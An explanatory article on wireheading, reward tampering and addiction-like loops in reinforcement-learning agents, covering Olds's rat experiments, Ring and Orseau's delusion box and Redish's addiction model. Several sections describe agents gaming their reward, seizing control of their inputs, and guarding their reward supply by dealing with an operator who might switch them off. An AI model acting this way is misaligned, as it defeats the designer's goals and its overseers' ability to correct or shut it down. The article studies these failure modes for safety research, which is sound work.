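# Self-stimulating loops and addiction in agents with a reward module and a planner, and the watchdogs proposed against them

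## What a layered agent is and how it can trap itself

A self-stimulating loop forms when an animal or machine finds a way to trigger its own reward and keeps doing it, neglecting everything else. Neuroscientists first observed this in the 1950s, in rats that pressed a pedal thousands of times an hour to send current into their own brains, and people have compared it to drug addiction ever since. In machines, the problem arises mainly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a numerical score, the reward, that follows its actions.

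Many proposed designs for artificial agents have two layers. A reward module turns events or internal states into a number, and a planner predicts the results of possible actions and picks among them. A value function sits between the two. It is a learned estimate of how much reward follows from a given state, thought or plan, and it can be wrong.

In each cycle, the planner predicts where several courses of action would lead from the current situation. For each course, it adds the reward it expects along the way to the value function's estimate for the final situation, and it chooses the course with the highest total. After the agent acts, the reward module outputs a number, and a learning rule compares that number with the forecast and shifts the value function up or down to match. The planner uses the corrected estimates in the next cycle.

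The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, describes the human brain in much the same terms. More than 90% of it, including the cortex, belongs to what he calls the Learning Subsystem, whose output is useless at first and improves with experience. The rest, basically the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which has circuits specified in advance by the genome and sends reward signals to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes concedes that this sounds like the discredited "triune brain" theory, in which a lizard brain sits beneath the neocortex, but he rejects that theory's anatomy and evolutionary account. An engineer can use the design whether or not Byrnes is right about brains. Specialists would call it model-based reinforcement learning, and in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* Byrnes relates that field's terms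 to the more familiar idea of agents that have desires.

The planner has a much richer model of the world than the reward module does. In Byrnes's account, the Steering Subsystem has no direct access to concepts such as debt or popularity and relies on its own, much cruder processing of the senses. An artificial reward module may be cruder still, perhaps a few lines of code that check a sensor. The planner can therefore find ways to trigger the module that no designer foresaw, and the module cannot distinguish them from the events it was meant to reward. Each success raises the estimated value of states near the trigger, so the planner returns to them more often and gains less and less experience of anything else.

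### Discounting, and an agent with a button

To see when an agent stays in such a loop, it helps to put numbers on it. A state is everything about the present situation that bears on what happens next. In each state the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. The usual aim is to maximise the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

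Here r₀ is the reward on the first step, r₁ the reward on the next, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value when γ = 0.9 and about 90% when γ = 0.99. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite. For example, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ).

Suppose the agent has two options. Each press of a button gives a reward of 1. A task takes eight steps and gives a reward of 10 on the eighth, and the agent can repeat it without limit. Pressing the button forever is worth 1/(1 − γ). Repeating the task forever is worth 10γ⁷/(1 − γ⁸), because the first reward is delayed by seven steps and another follows every eight steps.

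| Discount factor | Button paying 1 | Task | Button paying 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 8.4 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 121 | 200 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,246 | 2,000 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent is right to press the button forever, because doing so gives the larger discounted sum of rewards. At 0.99 it should do the task instead, and the switch comes just above 0.94. A more patient agent therefore escapes this particular trap, but this doesn't show that short-sightedness is the whole problem.

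Patience helps only when the task yields more reward per step than the shortcut. Here the task yields 10 over eight steps, or 1.25 per step, while the button yields 1 per step. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the comparison approaches one between these averages, so the agent prefers the task. If the button yields 2 per step, its average is higher and the delay in the task's reward only widens the gap, so the agent prefers the button at every discount factor. An agent that can set its own reward to any value will usually have a shortcut that yields more than real work could.

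An agent can also be trapped when the task is the better choice. With the button that pays 1 and γ at 0.99, a planner that looks only five steps ahead counts about 4.9 from five presses. Five steps of the task pay nothing, so the decision depends on the value function's estimate of being five steps into the task. The correct value is about 127, which is high enough to make the planner choose the task, but an agent that has never finished the task has had no chance to learn it. If its estimate is still zero, the agent chooses the button, and pressing it provides no experience that would correct the estimate.

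Experiments show that the plan an agent learns can be much worse than the best plan available. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents on a small grid puzzle in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents earned reward for reaching the goal and also for relieving artificial needs that built up over time. When Metoyer added an action that instantly reset those needs, 2 of 80 training runs solved the puzzle, compared with 71 of 80 without the action. Yet on all 200 sampled layouts that Metoyer checked after the experiments, the best plan that finished the puzzle earned more total reward than any that left it unfinished, so the agents failed because they didn't learn the best plan. That check assumes a full view of the grid, which the trained agents lacked. The word "addiction" fits the result only loosely, because the agents' choices stayed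 close to uniform across the available actions and many agents never settled into repeating the reset.

### Four faults that look alike from outside

An observer who sees an agent repeating itself and getting nowhere could be looking at any of several faults, and they need different repairs.

Sometimes the designer has rewarded the wrong thing. The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021) retells the best-known case, a program that learned a boat-racing game in 2016. The program earned points for picking up items along the course, and it learned to skid in an endless circle collecting them instead of finishing the race. The scoring counted items correctly, but the item count was a poor measure of racing. Metoyer calls this farming, and his own example is an agent that drops a key and picks it up again because every pick-up earns a reward.

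Reward tampering goes further, because the agent changes the reward mechanism itself or the information that reaches it. Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), start from the fact that a reward function is a program running somewhere. An agent that can reach this program may have an incentive to alter the program's code or output. In the boat game, this would mean writing a huge number straight into the score. The case of Metoyer's agents is slightly different, because resetting their needs changed only the input to the reward formula.

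An addictive policy is a learned way of acting that keeps choosing an immediately rewarding option over greater long-term reward or the designer's goal. It can develop even when the reward measure is sound and nothing interferes with it, because of how heavily the agent weighs the near future or what it happened to learn first. For example, the agent at the first button with γ = 0.9 collects 1 per step when it could average 1.25. In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018), Behzadan and colleagues applied a computational model of drug addiction to programs that play the game Snake, with drug-like surges of reward added to the game.

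Ordinary bugs can also trap an agent in a loop. A planner may retry a failed action forever because no part of the program records the failure, or one rule may keep opening a window to let in air while another shuts it to save heat. Reward causes neither loop, so a rough way to tell such bugs from reward-driven loops is to set every reward to zero and give the agent time to relearn its values. A loop sustained by reward should then weaken, while a bug will continue as before.

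These faults can occur together, and writers don't agree on how to distinguish them. The Next Web uses "wireheading", "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" for the same glitch. Africa and Ting, in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), treat wireheading as the special case of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the measurement. Metoyer distinguishes farming from wireheading. Africa and Ting give a good practical reason for using separate terms, which is that the faults need different fixes. A badly specified reward calls for a better specification, whereas tampering calls for an architecture in which the agent cannot gain control of its reward signal. In the boat race, for example, more careful scoring would not stop a program that can change its recorded score.

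### Why the "deadlock" is a livelock

An agent is in a "pleasure-seeking deadlock" when it keeps triggering its own reward and stops making progress on anything else. This is not an established technical term, and both "pleasure-seeking" and "deadlock" are slightly inaccurate.

In computing terms, an agent that keeps pressing its own reward button is closer to a livelock than a deadlock. In a deadlock, processes are stuck waiting for each other, as when one holds the printer and waits for the scanner while another holds the scanner and waits for the printer. The agent isn't waiting for anything. Its program runs, its state changes, and reward arrives on schedule. A livelock is endless activity without progress, as when two people in a corridor keep stepping aside in the same direction. The term still fits imperfectly, because the processes in a textbook livelock keep reacting to one another,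 and because the agent is making excellent progress by reward, the only measure it has, and lacks progress only toward the designer's goal.

A monitor that only checks whether a program has frozen would miss a self-stimulating loop, because the agent is still running. A watchdog, a component outside the agent's ordinary decision process that can interrupt or reset it, would have to check something else, such as whether the agent is doing any of its assigned work.

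The nearest standard term is wireheading, which means stimulating the reward mechanism directly instead of achieving what it was meant to reward. The Next Web traces the word "wirehead" to a 1969 story by the science-fiction writer Larry Niven. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes the problem as an incentive for reinforcement-learning agents to shortcut the reward sensor. An agent can wirehead without malfunctioning. *AIXIjs* (2017), a guide to a software demonstration of reinforcement-learning agents, says wireheading is almost by definition the most rational course for an agent whose goal is to maximise reward.

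Wireheading and the livelock can each occur without the other. The racing boat got stuck without tampering with its reward mechanism. In Metoyer's puzzle, the best plan includes one or two presses of the reset action and then reaches the goal, so an agent can tamper and still finish its work. According to The Next Web, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested a more worrying case, in which a highly capable agent that has secured its reward might put all its ability into keeping anyone from disturbing the supply.

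### The rats, and what they wanted

The idea goes back to an accident in 1953. The psychologist James Olds had placed a rat with a wire in its brain in an enclosure about three feet square. *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* (Olds, 1970) recounts that he decided, for no very good reason, to deliver about half a second of current each time the rat entered one corner. The rat left, circled and came back. It came back sooner after the second pulse, and after the third it stayed. Many psychologists then held that a reward is only relief from a need or discomfort, but this rat seemed to be working to get something. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the effect. *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) credits that paper with transforming the understanding of motivation, emotion and reward.

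*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes the next step, in which rats controlled the current themselves by pressing a pedal in a small box. With no current, a rat pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident, and five times an hour or fewer after that. With a rewarding electrode, the rate rose to at least 200 an hour, and at some sites it reached 7,000. In one early survey of 76 electrode positions, rats sought stimulation at 36 and avoided it at 11. Rats would also cross a grid that shocked their feet to reach the pedal, and they put up with more pain for the current than rats that had gone a full day without food would bear for a meal.

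Even in the founding experiments, direct brain stimulation did not always produce an insatiable animal, and the result depended on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Animals with electrodes further forward, in the telencephalon, slowed down. One pressed 1,000 times when it had the pedal for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in 24 hours when the pedal was always available. Olds took this as real satiation.

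According to The Next Web, no rats died in the original experiments, despite the story that rats with electrodes press until they starve. The starvation results come from a particular arrangement, which Olds describes in 1970. The rats could get food for only 45 minutes a day, just long enough for a sustaining meal, and in that time a second pedal offered brain stimulation. They gave up food almost entirely and would have died if the experimenter had not stepped in. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, studied the same sort of conflict in food-deprived rats. The Next Web also mentions a 1971 study in which the animals seemingly chose stimulation over food to the point of starving themselves.

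*Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation* (Valenstein and Beer, 1964) describes a rat that had the current available around the clock for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, some 840,000 in all, and showed no sign of stopping when the experimenters ended the session. A rat cannot live that long without water, so it must have stopped pressing at times to drink. The current was strongly attractive in both settings, but it became lethal when food and stimulation competed for the same few minutes, because every press took time from the animal's only meal.

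In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) uses the starving rats to introduce machines that corrupt their own measure of success. Theorists study this problem with the "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. Hibbard cautions that mammal brains do not fit the formal definition of an agent that his mathematics requires.

Olds wrote that his first rat had "an excited and happy look", but what he measured was how often the rats pressed the lever. A high rate of pressing shows that an animal will work for the current, which researchers call wanting, but not that it enjoys the current, which they call liking. The Next Web reports that later neuroscientists have suggested the stimulation may have produced wanting without any liking.

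Brain stimulation can evidently produce both pleasure and an urge to repeat it, and the urge can survive without the pleasure. Olds's 1970 account describes sites, found by Warren Roberts, where stimulation seemed to reward and punish at once. At some of them, an animal shut in with the pedal would press it very fast, as if it could not get enough, but would bolt from the box if it found a way out. Anyone who counted only the presses would have called such a site a pleasure centre. Human reports suggest at least some pleasure. Olds describes patients' reports as often confused but repeatedly positive, and patients of the psychiatrist Robert Heath spoke in the 1960s of intense pleasure along with an overwhelming urge to repeat the stimulation. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (2026) describes a similar split in conditions such as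 compulsive gambling and gaming, where people often continue in order to quiet a craving and get little enjoyment from it. The review also notes that dopamine, a chemical messenger prominent in the brain's reward system, is more than a pleasure molecule.

For artificial agents, "reward-seeking" is the right term rather than "pleasure", because it covers everything the agent can be shown to do. It was never certain that the rats felt pleasure, and the agent with the button can trap itself without it. The trap requires only a number, a way of adding up numbers and a rule for choosing the largest total. If either wanting or liking has a counterpart in the agent, it is wanting, since the value function ranks the options and the planner pursues the highest-ranked one.

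## The delusion box, where formal agents are offered control of their inputs

Metoyer's agents got stuck because they never learned the best plan, but an agent that planned perfectly could still get stuck. Ring and Orseau (2011) make the standard formal argument for this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagined giving four idealised agents a delusion box, a device that could rewrite anything the agents observed, and argued that three of the four would use it. LessWrong's *Delusion Box* credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with a similar earlier argument about agents taking over their own reward channel.

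### An agent that plans over every computable world

All four agents are variations on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal reinforcement-learning agent. At each step the agent sends an action to its environment and receives an observation. It doesn't know what the environment is, so it gives a weight to every computer program that could have produced the observations so far. In AIXI each extra bit of program length halves the weight, so simpler worlds count for more.

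To choose an action, the agent works through every future that could follow. If h is the history so far, a the next action and o the next observation, the calculation is:

value(h) = w · u(h) + the highest value(h, a) over all actions a

value(h, a) = the sum over all o of ρ(o | h, a) · value(h, a, o)

Here u is the utility function, which scores each history; w sets how much each future step counts; and ρ is the agent's probability for each observation. The search over futures is the planner, and u serves as the reward module. The planner computes the expected total exactly, so there is no learned value function between them. Unlike the agent with the button, this agent therefore can't fall into a loop through bad estimates.

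The delusion box sits between the world and the agent's senses. Ring and Orseau split each action into two parts, an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program for the box. The inner environment produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts, but they assume it has explored enough to be nearly certain that the box exists.

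The box stands for any control an agent has over its own inputs, such as access to the hardware that issues its reward. The *AIXIjs* demonstration includes a simple version, a grid world with one special tile. An agent that steps on the tile can alter its sensors so that every later reward reads as about 10¹⁶, the largest integer JavaScript handles safely.

### Three agents that use the box

The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and its utility is the latest reward. It weights all rewards equally up to a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores later ones. It can use the box to replace the reward with a constant 1.

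Whether it does so depends on how confident it is that the box exists. Let P be that probability, and let r̄ be the average reward per step that the agent expects if the box exists but it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), a generous figure that assumes perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

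P > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 per step from doing tasks switches to the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box works, and one that expects 0.9 switches by 91%. Patience could help with the button, but it doesn't help here because the box gives the maximum possible reward.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 the first time its observations show that it has reached its goal, and 0 at every other step. Each step of delay halves the value. For example, a robot whose goal is to see a finished wall might need k steps to produce the right observations with the box and l steps to build the wall. It will use the box if P, the probability that the box exists, is greater than 2^(k − l). If faking the wall takes one step and building it takes eight, the threshold is 1/128, so even a 1% chance that the box exists is enough. The threshold is this low largely because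 the discounting is steep. If each step of delay reduced the value by only 1%, the threshold would be about 93%.

The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. The real world is hard to predict, but a box that outputs zeros forever is easy. Ring and Orseau rely on the result that an ideal predictor makes roughly −log ρ errors while learning an environment, where ρ is the environment's prior weight. The worlds with a box have more combined weight than the true world alone, so the agent becomes convinced that a box exists before it works out which world it is in. If the worlds with a box have a combined weight of 2⁻²⁰ and the true world has a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰, the agent makes about 20 errors before it believes in the box. It can then avoid the other 180 by observing only the box's output from then on.

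The reinforcement-learning agent uses the box to change only its reward and still sees everything else, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations, so they can no longer see their environment. Ring and Orseau thought this loss of sight was closer to human drug use than the reinforcement-learning agent's condition, because the reinforcement-learning agent can still reason and take in information.

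### The knowledge-seeking agent

The knowledge-seeking agent has the utility function −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the probability it originally gave to its history. It counts this utility only at a point a fixed number of steps ahead. It does best by seeing things it thought improbable, since each surprise rules out many candidate worlds. The agent writes the box's program, so the program's output can't surprise it. With the box always on, the agent could never tell one world with a box from another, so it does better to turn the box off and observe the inner environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not use the box consistently, which doesn't rule out occasional use. They also conclude that such a design may be the best suited to artificial general intelligence.

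That recommendation is too generous. Hibbard points out that the argument may depend on the box being unable to produce random output. Any particular sequence of random noise is improbable, so noise would keep ρ(h) low without teaching the agent anything about the world. Noise outside the box causes the same problem. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Orseau's agent works poorly in worlds with randomness because noise distracts it from telling one environment from another. In principle, the agent could watch static indefinitely, which would be a self-stimulating loop in an agent that has no reward signal.

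The weakness disappears in worlds without randomness. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that the agent's behaviour converges to the optimum in such worlds. In 2013, Orseau and colleagues also introduced a version that values expected information about which world it is in. Static doesn't attract this version because it carries no such information. But neither version has a built-in reason to do a job for its designers, and Hibbard warns that knowledge-seeking agents may still take harmful actions to achieve their goals.

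### When the environment can rewrite the agent

The agents so far risked nothing by using the box, because nothing could harm them. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) began to relax this assumption by letting the environment read the agent's program. It also introduced the Simpleton Gambit, which LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes as an offer of extremely high reward to an agent if it makes itself unable to do anything but a default action.

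In the second half of the delusion-box paper, the environment can also overwrite the agent's program. Each action gains a third part, in which the agent proposes its next program, and each observation comes with the program that will actually run next. The agent predicts what an altered program would do but scores those futures with its original utility function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the option of self-modification is harmless only for agents that evaluate the future this way.

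For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its program matches the original and 0 otherwise. Exploring helps this agent spot dangers, but in some environments it will stop exploring. Suppose action 0 causes the environment to delete the program for one step and then restore it, while action 1 is harmless. Once the agent is sure enough of this, it never chooses action 0 again, so it would not find out if action 0 later became safe. The agent normally avoids the delusion box because the box can't give it any information about threats.

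The reinforcement-learning agent ends up behaving like the survival agent. Ring and Orseau argue this for a special case with only two possible programs, the original agent, which always sets the reward to 1, and a "simpleton", which repeats one action forever and makes the box output a reward of 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the program is intact. This is the survival agent's utility function, so the two agents behave identically if both know the true environment.

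The choice is less straightforward for the other agents. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents need to see threats to survive, but cannot see them while using the box. For the prediction-seeking agent, each observation of the world also risks a prediction error. The knowledge-seeking agent has reason to stay intact to keep learning, but it gains nothing from survival alone, so it does not reduce to a survival agent.

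### What the argument proves

Ring and Orseau present most of these results as "statements" backed by "arguments", which they acknowledge are less rigorous than theorems and proofs. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, agrees that the arguments for the first three agents are not complete proofs, though they look formal. The inequalities for the reinforcement-learning and goal-seeking agents do follow from their assumptions. The assumption that the agent becomes confident enough that the box exists is weaker, because nothing in the planner guarantees it. To argue that the survival agent stops exploring, Ring and Orseau use a proof technique that Orseau had applied to AIXI. An agent that settles early into a safe routine might never discover its box.

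The claims about the knowledge-seeking agent and about the match with the survival agent concern agents that already know the true environment. Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to come to behave the same way, but have not proved it. The match also depends on allowing only two programs. If the environment could install a third program that did nothing except hold the reward at 1, the survival agent would resist it, but the reinforcement-learning agent would be indifferent as long as the supply of reward was equally safe, because it values the reward and not its own program.

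The agents also have unlimited computing power, even in the second setup, where the program is stored in the environment but runs on an infinitely fast outside machine. This rules out the short planning horizon and bad estimates that trapped the agent with the button, so the argument shows that better planning alone doesn't remove the attraction of the box. It doesn't show that a limited planner would find the box, or that the box would be worth searching for.

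Later work has tried to put the agent fully inside its world. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) drops the assumption of perfect memory, since the environment can alter a real agent's memory. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) describes agents that the environment itself computes, within its own limits of time and space. The problem remains open. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter liken the original AIXI to a person playing a video game, who has no reason to think the game is simulating him. They doubt that the most extreme space-time model, which makes very few assumptions, is a useful theory of intelligence.

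The argument also holds only if the agent's utility function depends on what it observes. Hibbard instead defines utility over the agent's learned model of the world, and in his examples such agents do not use the box.

### Whether the agent stays inert or guards its supply

In the first setup, a reinforcement-learning agent in the box would be more or less harmless. The inner environment can't alter the box's program, so once the reward is fixed at 1, every ordinary action is equally good. Ring and Orseau specify that the agent breaks ties in alphabetical order, so it would repeat the first action on its list forever. This is the purest form of the pleasure-seeking deadlock, although any remaining doubt about the box could break the tie.

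Once the environment can rewrite the agent, the agent has a reason to act, and it loses no reward by acting. The box program and the ordinary action are separate parts of the same move, so the agent can hold its reward at 1 while it watches for threats and deals with them. If it needed something like food to keep running, it could get some in the same way, so it avoids the conflict that nearly starved Olds's rats.

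Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might look for a safe state before using the box, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. These options suit the reinforcement-learning agent even better, because it can still see its surroundings. One threat it would want to deal with is an operator who might switch it off. More generally, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give it.

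A designer might try to protect the reward mechanism by having it punish tampering. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers such a mechanism, built into the agent as a black box that issues rewards, and observes that an agent told to get high output from the box will be motivated to hack it. The planner would then look for a way around the punishment too.

How hard the agent works to protect its supply depends partly on how far ahead it looks, which the word "addiction" doesn't convey. If it considers only the next 100 steps, a shutdown 500 steps away won't affect its choices until the shutdown is within 100 steps, when it may be too late to prevent it.

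Whether an agent would guard the box also depends on the reward scale. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) models death as the point at which observations stop, and proves that for an agent that maximises total reward, this is equivalent to entering a state that pays 0 forever. An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death if rewards are never negative, and seeks it if they are always negative. On a scale from −1 to 0, the box could supply at most 0, the same as death, so the agent would have no reason to guard it. Using this scale is a poor safety measure, because an agent without a box would often prefer death to work.

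Martin and colleagues also prove that the longer AIXI survives, the closer its estimate of its risk of death on its current path falls to zero, whatever the true risk, though it may still expect to die if it leaves that path. An AIXI that had spent a long time in the box might therefore stop guarding against real dangers while refusing to change its routine. This result depends on treating a gap in AIXI's probabilities as a chance of death, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide.

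These results make inertness a special case, which requires that nothing can interrupt the supply, or that the agent can't foresee the interruption or do anything about it. A machine in a building with a power switch does not meet the first condition.

### How far the rat analogy carries

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) calls the analogy with Olds and Milner's rats precise for the reinforcement-learning agent, whose own action raises its reward, as the rat's did. The other agents have no reward signal, so no analogy can be as close for them, but he considers the delusion box a natural way to extend the idea of wireheading to them.

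The rat experiments therefore offer little support for the claim that a robot would show itself a picture of a finished wall. That claim depends on how the robot's utility function is defined. Everitt and Hutter later kept to the case closer to the rat experiments. Their "self-delusion function" changes only the reward number, for example by turning every reward into 1.

The word "delusion" can mislead, because the agent need not be deceived. Its history includes its own actions, and therefore the program it gave the box. The robot that fakes the wall can know that it has built nothing, but its utility function depends only on what the robot observes.

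## Addiction in a Snake-playing agent and in hierarchical models of drug seeking

Unlike Ring and Orseau's idealised agents, an agent that learns its values from experience can be misled through its learning rule. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), the neuroscientist David Redish proposed that cocaine does this in the brain. In his model, the drug gives an ordinary reward but also produces a false error signal that keeps raising the drug's estimated value.

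### A prediction error that never reaches zero

Redish started from temporal-difference learning, a common way of correcting a value function after each step. When the agent moves from an old state to a new one, the prediction error δ (delta) is

δ = γ(reward + value of the new state) − value of the old state.

The agent then multiplies δ by the learning rate and adds the result to the value of the old state. In *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, Redish (2021) illustrates this with a soda machine. If you pay for one can and get two, the error δ is positive and you become keener on the machine. If you get nothing, the error is negative and you become less keen. If you get exactly one, the error is zero, so you enjoy the drink but learn nothing.

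In the 1990s, neuroscientists found that dopamine cells behave much as δ does. They burst after a surprising reward, and once a cue reliably predicts the reward, they burst at the cue instead. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, so Redish reasoned that it should produce a positive error even when the user fully expects the drug. He changed the rule to

δ = the larger of D and [γ(reward + value of the new state) − value of the old state + D],

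where D is the size of the drug's dopamine surge. The error can therefore never fall below D.

Suppose food and a drug each give a reward of 10, the learning rate is 0.1, D is 2 and there is no discounting. The table shows the value an agent would learn for each, starting from zero. The middle column shows what would happen if the drug added 2 to the error without Redish's floor.

| Times taken | Food | Drug, D added but no floor | Drug, Redish's rule |
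|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 10.5 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 11.9 | 16.6 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 26.6 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 206.6 |

With the floor, every dose adds at least 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to the value the agent assigns to the drug, so that value grows without limit. After 1,000 doses it is more than 200, although the reward is still 10. Without the floor, the drug would act like a slightly better reward, and its value would stop rising at 12.

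Unlike the short-sighted agent with the button, which correctly estimated its discounted reward, Redish's agent has false estimates that get worse with more experience of the drug. Punishing it when it takes the drug doesn't help either. Even if the reward were −100, the floor would still set the error at 2 and the value would still rise.

The agent still does not always choose the drug. In Redish's simulations, the drug had a reward of 1 and a D of only 0.025, and the agent chose between options in proportion to their learned values. Raising the cost of each choice reduced drug taking, but only about half as steeply as it reduced the pursuit of natural rewards. A large enough alternative reward could also draw the agent away from the drug, but less easily as its experience of the drug grew. Redish suggests that this could explain why treatment programmes that give drug users vouchers for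 abstaining have only partial success. His model implies that vouchers should work best early in a person's drug use.

Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that values in a real brain grow without limit, because the body compensates for repeated exposure. He also ran simulations in which dopamine lost 1% of its effectiveness with each dose. The agent behaved much as before, but the values stayed finite. In the example above, the increments of 0.2 would shrink in the same way and add up to less than 20.

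### What the rats did

Researchers can test a consequence of the floor with a standard procedure called blocking. A rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then presents the light and a tone together before the same food. The rat learns little about the tone, because the light already predicts the food and the error is zero. If cocaine always produces a positive error, a rat given cocaine instead of food should learn about the tone anyway, so blocking should fail.

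Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, ran this test and found that blocking occurred with cocaine, as it does with food. Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010), in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, tested the claim that every dose adds value. They trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose on the other. Under Redish's model, the remaining lever should have gained value, because even a small dose produces a positive error. If the rats had learned what dose to expect, the smaller dose would fall short and the lever should lose value. Redish accepts that the results went against his model.

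A later experiment gave the model some support. Jaffe and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of blocking in nicotine high-responders as a possible factor*, gave 134 rats either food or nicotine and then measured how hard they would work for the second cue alone. In the food group, rats made 59% of their presses on the active lever when the first cue should have blocked learning about the second, and 69% when it should not have. The nicotine group showed no significant difference. According to Redish, most rats showed ordinary blocking with nicotine, and only those that responded most strongly to the drug did not.

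This is weaker support than Redish suggests. He writes that the same strong responders showed blocking with food, but Jaffe and colleagues assigned each rat to only one reward, so they could not have compared the two in the same animal. Failing to find a difference is also weaker evidence than finding one.

Redish also predicted that experienced animals would show two surges of dopamine, one at the cue and one at the drug. Researchers later observed both, but in different parts of the nucleus accumbens (a region deep in the brain), whereas his model has a single error signal.

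At best, then, the floor describes a minority of animals. That would fit other drug experiments, in which most animals cut back when the drug becomes harder to get and a small proportion do not. Redish now regards addiction as a symptom with several possible causes, including runaway values, a quick shift to habit, false beliefs and steep discounting of future rewards. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* suggests more broadly that current models may fit the lived experience of addiction poorly.

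The question is easier to settle for an artificial agent, because an engineer can read its learning rule. If a programmer accidentally clipped the prediction error so that it never fell below 2, the agent would reproduce the addiction in Redish's model, whether or not any rat learns that way.

### The Snake experiment

Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy proposed in 2018 that researchers study failures of AI systems as if they were psychological disorders, which they call a psychopathological approach. Reinforcement learning drew on neuroscience, and neuroscientists have since used it to model schizophrenia and addiction. The three researchers wanted to use those models in AI safety to understand systems too complex to analyse in full. They took a first step in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* by applying the approach to the video game Snake.

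The player steers a constantly moving snake around a grid, and the game ends if the snake hits a wall or itself. Eating a healthy seed gives a reward of 20 and makes the snake one cell longer, which leaves it less room to move. The researchers added a "drug" fruit that is worth k times as much as a seed and makes the snake u cells longer. One seed and one drug are on the grid at any time, in random positions.

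The agent learns by Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that keeps a table of values. Each entry, a Q-value, estimates the discounted reward from taking a given action in a given state. The agent has no planner. It usually takes the action with the highest Q-value but sometimes explores at random.

Behzadan and colleagues define addictive behaviour by two conditions. Eating the drug must leave the snake in a worse position than eating a seed would, and the agent must prefer the drug anyway. If V is the value of the position after eating a seed, and eating the drug divides that value by some number l greater than 1, the agent prefers the drug when

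20k + γV/l > 20 + γV.

To find a reward large enough to guarantee this, they replaced V with the most reward a snake could collect by filling the board with healthy seeds. On their 8 × 8 grid, a snake that starts at length 4 has 60 cells left to fill, so the maximum is 60 × 20 = 1,200. The condition then becomes (k − 1)/γ > 60. A further condition, k < u, ensures that the drug is worse than seeds in the long run, because it yields less reward per cell of growth.

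They compared three versions of the game, all with γ = 0.9:

| Version | Reward per drug | Growth per drug | Reward from filling the board with drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug effect (k = 0, u = 0) | 0 | 0 cells | none |
| Small surge (k = 1.5, u = 4) | 30 | 4 cells | 450 |
| Large surge (k = 6, u = 8) | 120 | 8 cells | 900 |

The last version meets only k < u, though the paper presents it as meeting both conditions. With k = 6, (k − 1)/γ is about 5.6, but the other condition requires it to exceed 60. Meeting both would require k to exceed 55 and u to exceed k, so a single drug would nearly fill the board.

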